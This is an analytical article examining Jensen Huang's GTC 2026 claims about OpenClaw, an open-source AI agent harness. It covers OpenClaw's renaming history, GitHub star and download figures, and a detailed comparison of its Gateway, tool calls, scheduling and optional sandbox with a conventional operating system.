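# Jensen Huang's case for OpenClaw as the operating system for personal AI agents

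## What OpenClaw is and what Huang said about it

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a person's computer in response to chat messages. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. On 16 March 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said at the company's GTC conference that OpenClaw had done for AI agents what Windows did for the personal computer, and that every company needed a strategy for it. In the same speech, Huang conceded that companies could not safely run such a program on their networks in its current form. He then announced NemoClaw, a package of Nvidia software for running OpenClaw under restrictions.

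### One request, step by step

A user might message OpenClaw on WhatsApp and ask it to find a free evening next week and put dinner with Maria in the calendar. OpenClaw's readme lists coordinating calendars and checking inboxes among the program's uses.

OpenClaw uses a language model to work out what to do. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines such a model at its core as a next-token model. Given a stretch of text, it computes which token probably comes next, adds that token, and repeats. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and companies that rent out models usually charge by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Training, the much longer process that shapes the model, happens beforehand.

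A model on its own only produces text. To add an event to a calendar, for example, it needs other software to act on its output and report back. Raschka describes an agent as a control loop around the model, and the software that runs this loop is the harness. OpenClaw is a harness with no language model of its own, so the user connects one, either a commercial model in the cloud or an open one on the user's own hardware. The agent is the two working together, with the model choosing steps towards a goal and the harness carrying them out.

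The *Agent loop* page of OpenClaw's documentation lists the steps in order: intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. In the dinner example, the message first reaches the Gateway, a component that runs constantly and monitors the user's chat apps. OpenClaw then assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: the new message, the earlier conversation, stored notes about the user, and descriptions of the available tools. The model has no other access to the user's history or to the computer. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls context assembly the most consequential engineering decision in any such system.

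The harness sends this package to the model, which writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request for a particular tool with particular settings. Here it would request the calendar entries from Monday to Friday. OpenClaw intercepts the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Thursday is free, so the model writes a tool call to create a calendar entry. When called a third time, it writes a confirmation, which OpenClaw delivers through WhatsApp before saving the exchange to disk. One short message has taken three rounds of inference, each with a longer context, which is why agents tend to use more tokens than chatbots.

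The model only wrote requests, and the harness acted on the calendar with whatever permissions the user had granted. Both the comparison with an operating system and the worries about security are mostly about the harness.

An OpenClaw agent also differs from an ordinary chatbot in its persistence. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by Northeastern University's Bau Lab, emphasizes that the agent has its own workspace, files and memory, and keeps running when nobody is talking to it. A user could ask it to review the coming week's appointments every Sunday evening, and it would do so without another prompt. Nvidia calls this kind of long-running autonomous agent a "claw".

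### From Warelay to a foundation

OpenClaw began as a much smaller program. Willison (2026) traced its names by running a script over the project's revision history. The first commit, on 24 November 2025, calls it Warelay and describes a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a WhatsApp gateway for AI agents. By 19 December its subtitle was "Personal AI Assistant", which it kept when it was renamed Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January.

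The change from Clawdbot to Moltbot followed a trademark complaint. Steinberger had called his assistant Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's language model Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. He chose Moltbot with the project's community in a 5 a.m. session on the chat service Discord, then dropped it three days later because, as he wrote when announcing the name OpenClaw, it "never quite rolled off the tongue". By then the project had more than 100,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. A "lore" page in OpenClaw's documentation covers the same events more colourfully, but Willison's list is more reliable for dates. The lore page uses the name OpenClaw in an episode from 3 December 2025, eight weeks before Steinberger adopted it.

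OpenClaw's code has been under the MIT licence since at least January, according to its repository record at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. Nvidia therefore did not need permission to build on OpenClaw, although Huang said his engineers had worked with Steinberger.

On February 14, Steinberger, who blogs as steipete, announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had already spent thirteen years building a company and did not want to do it again. He wanted next to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he thought would take, among other things, a lot more thought about safety. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that OpenAI would keep supporting OpenClaw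 as an open-source project inside a foundation, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. By the time Huang spoke in March, OpenClaw's creator was an OpenAI employee who had described an agent for everyone as work still to be done.

The foundation opened in mid-2026. According to OpenClaw's launch post, it is a US charitable non-profit, a 501(c)(3), with a paid staff, and its job is to keep the software open, independent and under the MIT licence. The University of Michigan is its largest donor, OpenAI is another major donor, and Nvidia and Microsoft are among its partners. The foundation is modelled on the neutral organisations behind Linux, Apache and Mozilla, and it hopes OpenClaw will become "the Switzerland of AI", open to every model and laboratory.

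That neutrality is vulnerable because Steinberger leads a team inside OpenAI and, according to the same post, "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". OpenAI has promised to leave the project independent, and nothing in the post suggests that it has broken the promise. The licence is a firmer protection, because if OpenAI started to steer the project towards its own products, anyone could copy the existing code and continue without the company.

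The project released version 2.0 at the end of August 2026, adding shared sessions, role-based permissions and other features for teams. But Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, noted that public interest had cooled substantially since its peak in March, the month of Huang's speech.

### The announcement of 16 March 2026

GTC, originally short for GPU Technology Conference, is Nvidia's main annual event for developers, customers and investors. In 2026 it ran from 16 to 19 March in San Jose, California. NVIDIA (2026) reported more than 450 sponsors, 1,000 sessions and 2,000 speakers in its live blog. Huang's keynote lasted well over two hours and was mostly about chips, data centres and the economics of producing tokens. He turned to OpenClaw after an hour and 46 minutes and discussed it for a little over ten minutes.

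Huang introduced Steinberger, who was in the audience, and showed the command that installs OpenClaw. He explained that the program manages resources, schedules jobs and handles input and output, and said he would describe an operating system in the same terms. He told chief executives that they needed an OpenClaw strategy, just as they had once needed one for Linux, the web and Kubernetes. He then raised "one catch", which was that an agent inside a company can read sensitive information, execute code and communicate with the outside world. Huang said of this combination, "Obviously this can't possibly be allowed." His answer was NemoClaw, which combines OpenClaw with a runtime that limits what the agent can access. According to its product page, Nvidia has since extended NemoClaw to other harnesses.

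Accounts of the day often run together lines from two different texts, the press release and the speech. They are not interchangeable.

GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community* reproduces the press release almost in full, including a prepared statement by Huang. In it, he calls OpenClaw the "fastest-growing open source project in history". He describes Mac and Windows as the operating systems of the personal computer, then says, "OpenClaw is the operating system for personal AI." His description of OpenClaw as an operating system comes from this statement. Nvidia had already used the wording about growth on its live blog on 11 March, to advertise an event where visitors could build their own claw.

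Huang went further about OpenClaw's popularity on stage, calling it "the most popular open source project in the history of humanity" and saying it had surpassed in a few weeks what Linux did in thirty years, according to the transcript hosted by NVIDIA (2026). When he described it as an operating system, he compared it only with Windows, and he spoke of "agentic computers" and "personal agents" where the press release uses "personal AI".

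The difference between "fastest-growing" and "most popular" matters most. A growth curve can show which project is growing fastest, once people agree on what to count. Popularity means total use or esteem, and a project could easily set a growth record while far fewer people depend on it than on Linux. Growth figures therefore don't establish the stage version of the claim, that OpenClaw is the most popular.

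Kari Briski, Nvidia's head of generative AI software for enterprises, made a stronger claim than either version. She told reporters at a press briefing that OpenClaw was "likely the single most important software release in history". GamesBeat also reports this remark, but Huang did not repeat it in either text.

Nvidia's transcript of the speech is full of speech-recognition errors, so quoting it takes some care. OpenClaw appears as "open cloth" and "open cloud", and an agentic system becomes "a genetic system". Most of these errors are harmless, but one changes the meaning. In the transcript, Huang asks chief executives "what's your open source strategy?", which is advice companies have been hearing for decades. According to Nvidia's live blog, he actually asked about their OpenClaw strategy, which is much bolder advice because the program was not yet four months old. The foundation's launch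 post quotes the companion line as "Every company in the world today needs to have an OpenClaw strategy."

The blog also may not quote Huang exactly. In the transcript, he says that OpenClaw "has open sourced essentially the operating system of agentic computers", but the blog omits "essentially". Speech-recognition software makes mistakes, but it is unlikely to have added that word, so Huang was probably slightly more cautious on stage than his company's blog suggests. The video is the best source for his exact words.

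### The claims in Huang's case

Put together, the press release and the keynote make five claims:

1. OpenClaw grew faster than any open-source project before it and became the most popular of them all.
2. It is an operating system for personal agents, because it does for them the jobs that Windows does for programs on a PC.
3. It is a shared foundation for a whole industry, as three earlier technologies were: Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the world's servers; HTML, the format of web pages; and Kubernetes, which manages software across large numbers of machines. Every company therefore needs a strategy for it.
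4. Left as it is, it is too dangerous for a corporate network.
5. NemoClaw contains the danger well enough to make OpenClaw, in Huang's words, "enterprise ready".

Some of these points could be right even if others are wrong. Huang offered the growth figures as a sign of importance, but the number of users doesn't determine whether a program works like an operating system. The advice to companies carries more risk because it depends on OpenClaw lasting and on the restrictions holding. A company would waste money on a strategy for a program that competitors replaced within a year, and Huang himself had ruled out running such an agent without restrictions.

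Huang also had a commercial interest in promoting OpenClaw. The press release recommends Nvidia's Nemotron models and a range of Nvidia computers for running claws around the clock, and every step an agent takes uses inference, which runs on the kind of chips Nvidia sells. Nvidia does not own OpenClaw, however. Its code is free to everyone, and its creator had joined OpenAI a month before the keynote.

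## Was OpenClaw the fastest-growing open-source project in history?

OpenClaw gained GitHub stars faster than any other program on record, so the claim is right in that sense. But stars measure attention, and there is much less evidence about how many people use OpenClaw.

Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project with one click, without downloading anything. In *OpenClaw Just Passed React*, Griffiths describes a star as something between a bookmark, a like and a wave, and admits to starring projects without ever opening them.

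### The count of stars

The surge began in late January 2026, when OpenClaw gained 25,000 stars in one day, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. *Clawflare* (Adela, 2026) reported two million visitors to the project's website in one week. By 15 February, OpenClaw had 196,000 stars (Willison, 2026).

OpenClaw then overtook the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in GitHub stars. Tianzhou, in *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project*, reported more than 224,000 stars for OpenClaw and 218,000 for the kernel. About a week later OpenClaw passed React, a library for building web pages that had long been the most-starred software on the site. Tianzhou, in *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub*, reported more than 250,000 stars for OpenClaw by then. That figure was slightly too high, because Griffiths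 queried GitHub's database on 2 March and found 247,191 for OpenClaw and 243,438 for React.

Star History's tracking page *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* each give a count from after Huang's speech.

| Date in 2026 | Stars | Average gain per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 196,000 | 2,400 (from the first commit in late November 2025) | Willison |
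| 2 March | 247,191 | 3,400 | Griffiths |
| 19 May | 372,800 | 1,600 | Star History |
| 26 August | 388,000 | 150 | GitHub |

OpenClaw gained about 2,500 stars a day over its first 98 days and about 800 a day over the next 177. Nearly all of the stars in the second period came before late May, when growth slowed sharply. The autumn figures are less reliable. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post, puts the total at just over 390,000 on 2 October. If that is right, growth in stars had almost stopped by then.

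Some slowdown was inevitable, because an account can star a project only once and by spring most developers who follow AI news had presumably heard of OpenClaw. The star counts show that the burst of attention around Huang's speech was over by early summer, but not whether people stopped using the program. Users seldom remove a star, so the total would stay near 390,000 even if they had all uninstalled it.

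GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 repositories, or project pages, with fake-star campaigns involving some 301,000 accounts. The study predates OpenClaw, and there is no public evidence that anyone bought stars for it. Six million suspected fake stars would average about 320 per repository, so a campaign of that size would barely change OpenClaw's total.

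### How far the record reaches

An earlier GitHub repository, 996.ICU, may have grown just as fast. Chinese developers used it to protest against overwork in 2019, and by Griffiths's account it reached 250,000 stars in about three months. OpenClaw's 247,000 stars in 98 days looks more like a tie, though Griffiths says it broke the record. But 996.ICU contained no program to run, so OpenClaw holds the record if "project" means software. The nearest software precedent in Griffiths's data is AutoGPT, an early AI agent that reached 150,000 stars within a few months in 2023.

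OpenClaw ranked sixth on GitHub by total stars in May, but only seven of the twenty most-starred repositories in Griffiths's list were software that people could install. Most of the others were tutorials and reading lists, and the top one had 470,000 stars.

"In history" is also an overstatement. GitHub opened in 2008 and introduced stars in August 2012. Linux, Apache and Firefox had all spread before then, so stars can't be used to compare their early growth with OpenClaw's.

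GitHub also has many more users than it used to. Griffiths estimates that OpenClaw had four or five times as many potential users to draw on as React did when it started. React took 13 years to collect its 243,000 stars, or about 50 a day, so OpenClaw's early pace was roughly fifty times React's average. Dividing by five to adjust for the larger pool still leaves a tenfold gap. The comparison favors OpenClaw because it sets OpenClaw's best months against React's whole history, but a larger audience alone can't explain a difference of that size.

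Which project grew fastest can depend on the measure. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) ranks projects by growth in contributions, the work that people submit, and its list for 2025 starts with the Zen web browser and the coding agent Cline. OpenClaw was only weeks old at the end of that year. GitHub has since called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in its history, without saying what it counted. Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, call it "one of the fastest-growing", which is a safer claim when nobody has named the measure.

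By September OpenClaw was probably no longer the fastest-growing program even of its kind. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), another machine-written summary, reports that the rival Hermes Agent gained about 237,000 stars in six months. OpenClaw gained about 142,000 over roughly the same period. Its record for the first hundred days stands, but Huang's statement was probably out of date by the autumn.

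### The comparison with Linux

Huang said that OpenClaw had surpassed in a few weeks what Linux did in thirty years. His timescale for OpenClaw is fair if measured by GitHub stars. If its star count rose steadily between 15 February and 2 March, OpenClaw passed the Linux kernel on about 21 February, less than three months after its first commit and about four weeks after it went viral.

The thirty-year figure is misleading. Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux in 1991, but he didn't put a copy of the kernel on GitHub until 2011, and nobody could star it until 2012. Linux therefore received its 218,000 stars in less than 14 years.

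Kernel development doesn't take place on GitHub either. Programmers email their changes to the project's mailing lists, and the main repository is on the project's own site, kernel.org, so contributors never need to visit the GitHub page where people star Linux. Griffiths points out that Git, the version-control program GitHub depends on, isn't among the site's hundred most-starred projects.

Far more depends on Linux than on OpenClaw. According to Griffiths, Linux runs most cloud servers, most Android phones and most of the internet's infrastructure. Much of the web would go down without it. Most people who depend on it never chose it and may not know its name. OpenClaw's users have to seek it out and install it, and they would lose only an assistant if it disappeared. Griffiths, who runs OpenClaw and describes herself as extremely bullish on it, still names Linux as the most important open-source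 project on GitHub.

### Commits and contributors

GitHub also counts actions that take more effort than starring a project. A fork is a personal copy of a project's code, which a developer usually makes before changing the code. OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks by 26 August, although making a fork takes only a click and many owners never return to theirs. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main version.

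These figures kept climbing after the stars levelled off. Willison counted 10,000 commits and 600 contributors in mid-February. GitHub listed more than 80,000 commits in late August, so the pace had risen from about 120 a day to about 360. In a talk quoted by the newsletter The AI Corner, Steinberger said that almost 3,000 people had commits in the repository after eight months. More than 18,000 had opened a pull request or an issue (a bug report or feature request).

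According to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), version 2.0 alone had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. It contained over 16,000 pull requests, roughly half of all those the project had ever merged. This is better evidence for Huang's claim than the star count, because a contributor has at least tried to improve the program.

However, AI has made contributing much easier. Agents opened more than 40 per cent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). OpenClaw's maintainers, the people who review and merge changes, told GitHub that some contributors had used automated systems to search the project for faults and submit hundreds of pull requests at a time. Others copied existing pull requests because the project awarded badges for merged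 work, and a badge made the maintainers more likely to trust the next submission.

A contributor to OpenClaw need not be a person. Kip is an AI agent that runs on OpenClaw, on a Raspberry Pi, for its owner, Ben Welsh. Kip's *The Clawtributor* (2026) recounts that in September the project merged a pull request from Kip's account to stop long names from running into the next column of a display. Kip also received the title "Clawtributor" on the project's Discord server. The fix was useful, but an agent's pull request is little evidence of how many people have adopted the software.

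Coding agents have also helped real users contribute. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that a good proportion of the merged first-time pull requests came from people who were not developers and had a specific problem to solve. An agent wrote the code and a maintainer helped finish it. The number of contributors is therefore probably a better indication of use than the number of commits, which mostly reflects how much code agents can now produce.

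### Downloads and active users

Weekly downloads are the best available measure of use, and they rose as growth in stars slowed. Steinberger said in the same talk that downloads fell to a low of around 835,000 a week in May and later reached a record 4.7 million. During roughly the same months, the gain in stars fell to 150 a day.

He blamed the low point largely on Anthropic. OpenClaw worked best with Anthropic's models, and the company gave about 24 hours' notice that users could no longer run OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions. If he is right, downloads fell largely because OpenClaw became more expensive to run, which makes them a better measure of use than stars.

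A download is not necessarily a new user, but The AI Corner reports Steinberger's number as 4.7 million people. The OpenClaw foundation's launch post cites "4.5 million new claws being born every week", which also appears to be a download count. Download counters generally include every copy a computer fetches, including updates, reinstallations and automated tests. By Rudolph's count, OpenClaw put out 106 releases in its first 230 days, so a machine that installed every one would have produced about three downloads a week. If each download were a new user, the project would have been gaining nearly 20 million people a month, and neither Steinberger nor the foundation has claimed anything close to that.

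The number of active installations, meaning copies that are running and doing work, and the share of new users still using OpenClaw a month later would settle the question. There is no reliable public figure for either. Security researchers have counted installations exposed to the internet, but their scans miss every copy that its owner set up properly.

### Attention as an early sign of adoption

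Huang's defenders can reasonably answer that attention comes first and use takes time to build. Griffiths makes a version of this argument. React spread because employers asked for it and teams built their products on it, and it gained its stars gradually over those years. With OpenClaw, curiosity came first. Griffiths had expected it to stay among technical people for a while, but found a mother who runs shopping lists, meal plans and children's activities through it in a WhatsApp group, and a designer on maternity leave who set it up to use one-handed. These are anecdotes, but they describe people who had gone well beyond starring the project.

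AutoGPT is a reason for caution because it drew a similar burst of attention in spring 2023 before its stars plateaued. O'Reilly compares OpenClaw's rise directly with AutoGPT's. OpenClaw's stars have also plateaued, but its downloads reached a record high after the rush of stars ended, and hundreds of new contributors joined for version 2.0. This is consistent with a fair number of people who tried it out of curiosity having stayed, although repeated downloads and automated contributions could account for some of this activity.

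## Is OpenClaw an operating system?

OpenClaw is not an operating system by the usual definition. An operating system such as Windows, macOS or Linux controls a computer's hardware and shares it among programs, and OpenClaw is one of those programs. Huang's comparison makes more sense if "operating system" means the software that people build on and use directly. OpenClaw does for agents some of what Windows does for ordinary programs, but it leaves the rest to the underlying operating system, including most of the work of isolating programs from one another.

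### Huang's argument on stage

Huang based his case on a list of OpenClaw's functions. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote, he starts with the resources it manages: tools, file systems and language models. OpenClaw also does scheduling and runs cron jobs, which are tasks that start at set times. It breaks a prompt down into steps and can call on subagents, which each take on part of the work. It also has input and output, since the user can reach it in several ways and it answers by text or email. Huang then told the audience that he had just described an operating system.

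OpenClaw has these features, but so do many programs that are not usually considered operating systems. A web browser opens files and network connections, divides its time among dozens of tabs, starts extra processes and takes input from a keyboard, a mouse and a microphone. When Google built ChromeOS, an operating system based on its Chrome browser, it still needed Linux underneath.

Huang also shifts from saying that OpenClaw manages resources to saying that it can "access" tools, file systems and models. A word processor can access a file system too. Managing one means deciding where data goes on the disk and which programs may read it, and OpenClaw leaves that to the host computer.

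His second argument was historical. He said that Windows made it possible to create personal computers, and that OpenClaw has made it possible to create personal agents. Taken literally, the claim about Windows is wrong. Apple released the Apple II in 1977 and IBM released its PC in 1981, while the first version of Windows came out in 1985. Windows made PCs easier to use and gave software companies a common system to write for. OpenClaw wasn't the first personal agent either, so the comparison works better if Huang meant that both programs brought an existing idea to a much larger public. A program could do that without being built like an operating system, so the comparison with Windows should be assessed separately from the list of functions.

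### A request from start to finish

The list is easier to judge with a request that uses every function on it. In a bigger version of the dinner example, the user sends a WhatsApp message on a Thursday, asking for a suitable evening next week for dinner with Maria and three restaurants to choose from.

The message arrives at the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Gateway architecture*, each computer runs a single Gateway, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other chat services. These services work differently, so the Gateway needs a connector for each. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw converts incoming requests into a common format before processing them. After that, it makes little difference whether the user wrote on WhatsApp or Slack.

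The Gateway also accepts connections from the user's other devices. Once the user approves a phone, the phone can register its camera, screen recording or location with the Gateway. The agent could then use the phone's location to look for restaurants nearby.

OpenClaw handles one turn at a time in each conversation, or session. If a new message arrives while the agent is still working on an earlier one, the settings determine whether it waits, steers the current work or interrupts it. Each run claims the session's transcript before the model starts to write, and OpenClaw checks that claim whenever the run saves something. This stops a run from adding out-of-date text to the transcript after a newer run has replaced it.

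Then OpenClaw assembles the context, which includes the agent's skills. A skill is a folder containing instructions in Markdown, a simple text format. This user might have one called "restaurants" that lists booking sites to check and tells the agent to avoid chains. OpenClaw looks for skills in several places. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, when two skills have the same name, a copy in the agent's workspace takes priority, followed by copies in the user's personal folder, those supplied with OpenClaw, and finally those from plugins and extra directories. The user can therefore change a standard skill by saving an edited copy in the workspace. OpenClaw also leaves out any skill that is missing something it needs, such as a program or an access key.

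The agent can also draw on notes from past conversations. According to *Architecture Overview*, an unofficial guide, OpenClaw keeps these notes as Markdown files on the user's computer and searches them for relevant passages. If a file records that Maria is vegetarian but the search misses that line, the model won't receive it and may well suggest a steakhouse.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, including its own answer. According to freeCodeCamp, OpenClaw therefore reserves some of that space for the answer. In a long conversation, it makes room by replacing older messages with a summary, which is called compaction.

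The model reads the context and outputs a request for next week's calendar. OpenClaw checks the request's format before running the tool, and a plugin can block the request at this point. Wednesday evening is free. The model then requests three subagents, one for each restaurant. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes these as background runs, each with its own session, that report their results to the chat when they finish. While they run, the user can list them, read their logs, give them new instructions or stop them.

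The user has asked for much the same thing three weeks in a row, so the agent offers to do it on a schedule. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, OpenClaw prompts the model to look out for repeated requests and relies on it to notice them, with no separate mechanism for detecting repetition. The agent describes the plan in plain words, for example that it will suggest a dinner every Thursday at 18:00, and creates the job only if the user agrees. It runs the job immediately as a test. If the test fails, it removes the job and tells the user.

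After that, the Gateway determines when the job starts, with no input from the model. The Gateway has to be running at that time. It stores the schedule in a database, so the schedule survives a restart. Up to eight jobs normally run at once. If more are due and the computer has at least 1 GiB of free memory, the Gateway adds them one by one, up to a total of sixteen. A background agent job has an hour to finish unless the user sets a different limit.

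If the Gateway restarts while the dinner job is running, OpenClaw will usually retry the job once and ask the agent to check what it has already done, but it can't guarantee that each action happens only once. An agent that was also told to book a table, and did so just before the restart, might book a second one.

### How the parts compare

The table sets parts of a conventional operating system beside the closest thing in OpenClaw.

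| Part of an operating system | What it does | Closest part of OpenClaw | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lets programs use a device without knowing how it works inside | Connectors for chat services, models and paired devices | Close |
| System call | Lets a program ask for something it can't do alone, such as opening a file | Tool call | Close |
| Timed jobs | Start a task at a set time | Automations | Close |
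| Process | A running program with its own memory | A session or a subagent run, with its own conversation | Loose |
| Scheduler | Divides processor time among processes | Queues that decide which turn or job starts next | Loose |
| Memory management | Decides what each program keeps in working memory | Context assembly and compaction | Loose |
| Permissions | Limit what each user or program may do | Tool policies, command approvals and lists of allowed skills | Loose |
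| File system | Organises the data on a disk | None, since OpenClaw stores its files in the host's file system | Absent |
| Isolation | Stops programs from interfering with one another | An optional sandbox | Absent by default |

The tool call is probably Huang's best evidence. An ordinary program can't read from the disk by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request, does the work and returns the result. A language model depends on OpenClaw in much the same way, but a tool call can be much broader than a system call, which requests something narrow, such as reading a certain number of bytes from an open file. One of OpenClaw's tools accepts shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, so a single tool call can request almost anything the user's account can do.

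OpenClaw's timed jobs also closely match cron, although cron is an ordinary program that runs on top of the kernel. So are the shell, the file manager and much else that comes with an operating system. OpenClaw resembles these programs more than it resembles the kernel. This helps the comparison with Windows a little, because most people use "Windows" to mean the whole package.

OpenClaw's scheduling resembles an operating system's but differs when several jobs compete. Windows and Linux interrupt running programs many times a second so that each gets a turn on the processor. OpenClaw controls when jobs start, but it never stops a running job to make room for another, so a job that hangs can hold its place until it reaches its time limit.

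Subagents resemble processes in that the user can list and stop them, and each has its own conversation. But without a sandbox, their tools all run on the host computer, where one subagent can change or delete a file that another is using. Processes belonging to the same user can do that too, but an operating system protects each process's working memory from the others.

Huang's list includes breaking a request into steps, which the table leaves out because a conventional operating system doesn't do it. Windows opens the calendar when the user clicks on it, but it doesn't work out whether Wednesday or Thursday would be better for dinner. OpenClaw relies on a separate language model for that, so the most impressive item on the list comes largely from outside OpenClaw.

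### Earlier operating systems for language models

More than two years before Huang presented the idea, Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested in his talk *Intro to Large Language Models* (2023) thinking of a language model as the kernel of a new kind of operating system. In his comparison, the text that the model can read at one time corresponded to a computer's working memory, and files and the web corresponded to its disk. The model moved information between the two and used tools such as a calculator or a browser. OpenClaw looks a lot like a working version of this design, but Karpathy put the model at the centre, while Huang treated it as one of the resources that the operating system manages. In Karpathy's version, Claude or GPT would have the better claim to be the operating system, and OpenClaw would be the software around it.

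A group at Rutgers University led by Kai Mei took the idea more literally in *AIOS* (2024). Many agents may have to share one model, and a long request from one can hold up the rest. To address this, the group built a kernel for agents with a scheduler and managers for context, memory, storage, tools and access. The scheduler can interrupt the model in the middle of an answer, save its progress, serve another agent and come back later, much as Linux does with programs. Mei and colleagues reported that agents ran up to 2.1 times as fast with this kernel. OpenClaw usually sends whole requests to a model provider and leaves scheduling to the provider, so AIOS is technically closer to an operating system, though it still works alongside a conventional kernel.

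### Running on top of another system

The simplest objection to Huang is that OpenClaw already runs on an operating system. Windows, macOS or Linux reads the disk, sends data over the network and allocates OpenClaw's processor time. OpenClaw also relies on a standard macOS or Linux service to restart its Gateway automatically. The computer keeps working if OpenClaw stops, but OpenClaw needs the host system to run.

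Wang and colleagues also distinguish OpenClaw from the host system. They describe it as an agent framework that runs on devices the user controls, and they divide it into seven components. The last component, the execution nodes, connects OpenClaw to the host's files, command line and browsers.

Running on top of another operating system doesn't rule OpenClaw out as one. Huang's comparison to Windows supports this, because early versions of Windows ran on top of MS-DOS, Microsoft's older operating system. Users started the computer in MS-DOS and then launched Windows from there. Android is similarly built on the Linux kernel, and few people would deny that it is an operating system.

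Early Windows had a large body of software that couldn't run without it, which OpenClaw mostly lacks. Windows programs relied on it to draw menus and print pages, so they wouldn't work under MS-DOS alone. An OpenClaw agent spends much of its time using a browser, a command line and online services that work without OpenClaw. Plugins are the closest equivalent to Windows programs because they attach to specific points in OpenClaw's code.

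### Keeping programs apart

The lack of isolation is a harder objection to answer. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the sandbox is off by default, and OpenClaw runs shell commands on the Gateway's computer without asking. The developers designed the standard setup as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a paired device running commands without asking is "expected behavior, not a bug", unless the user needs something stricter.

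A modern operating system stops a badly written game from overwriting a banking program's memory. OpenClaw's default setup has no comparable barrier between an agent's tasks. The same agent may read a stranger's website and the user's email, with the same access to the computer during both. Unless the user has added restrictions, whether something the agent reads in one task affects another depends mostly on the model.

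Users who turn the sandbox on get much better protection. The standard version uses Docker or Podman, which run software in closed containers. Inside, the agent's commands have no network access or administrator rights and can't alter the container's system files. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that the Gateway, where OpenClaw keeps the user's credentials, stays outside the container. If a configuration calls for a sandbox and none is available, OpenClaw doesn't run the command, which is safer than running it on the host without warning.

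The settings leave some gaps. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a user can sandbox every session except the main one, and an "elevated" setting lets shell commands run outside the sandbox. Lists of allowed skills control which skills an agent can see, but OpenClaw warns that they don't restrict the shell. An agent without the "restaurants" skill could still open the same booking sites from the command line.

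To restrict the shell, the developers recommend a sandbox, limits on commands, separate credentials for each service, or a separate user account on the host. Several of these rely on an existing operating system to enforce the restrictions that OpenClaw sets. Docker, for example, uses features of the Linux kernel to keep containers apart, and on a Mac it runs a small Linux system to do this.

A defender of Huang could point out that MS-DOS had no isolation either. Any program could overwrite another's memory, and Apple's Macintosh system offered little protection until Mac OS X in 2001. People still called both of them operating systems, so the lack of a sandbox doesn't by itself disqualify OpenClaw.

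The term "operating system" seems to fit OpenClaw, but OpenClaw needs isolation more than MS-DOS did. An agent that handles email and browses the web spends the day processing messages from strangers, which a home computer in 1985 rarely did. Huang evidently saw this need too, because NemoClaw's main addition is OpenShell, a runtime that confines the agent.

### Harness, middleware or platform

"Harness" is the more exact term for OpenClaw, which runs the loop around a language model. "Middleware" would also fit, which is programmers' word for software that sits between an operating system and applications and connects them. Huang's audience would have learned more about how OpenClaw works from either word, though neither is as catchy as "operating system".

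Engineers have used "operating system" loosely before. The Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for building robots, normally runs on top of Linux and is closer to middleware. Roboticists know this but use the name anyway, and they understand it to mean that the software provides a common base, so each laboratory doesn't have to write its own code for passing messages between a camera and an arm.

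Huang seems to have meant something similar. He called agentic systems "the new computer" and said OpenClaw had given the whole industry an open-source stack to "go do something with". On this reading, the operating system is whatever layer people talk to and developers build on, and which program controls the disk matters less.

OpenClaw meets the first half of that description fairly well for its regular users. The person planning dinner never opens a calendar or a browser and may not know which tools the agent used. But they still see WhatsApp, on a phone that runs Android or iOS. If they switched to another agent in the same chat, the screen would look much the same, whereas someone who switches from Windows to a Mac notices at once.

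Developers can build on OpenClaw through a public registry of skills called ClawHub, an interface that connects other programs to the Gateway, and plugins that can intervene at many points, such as just before a tool runs. Skills are the easiest of these to take elsewhere. They consist mainly of written instructions, and OpenClaw can install them from an outside registry or an ordinary code repository. A company that writes a good skill for OpenClaw could probably adapt it for another harness in an afternoon, whereas moving a large Windows program to the Mac could take months. This makes building for OpenClaw less risky than building for Windows was, but it also gives developers much less reason to stay.

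## Is OpenClaw a common standard like Linux, HTML or Kubernetes?

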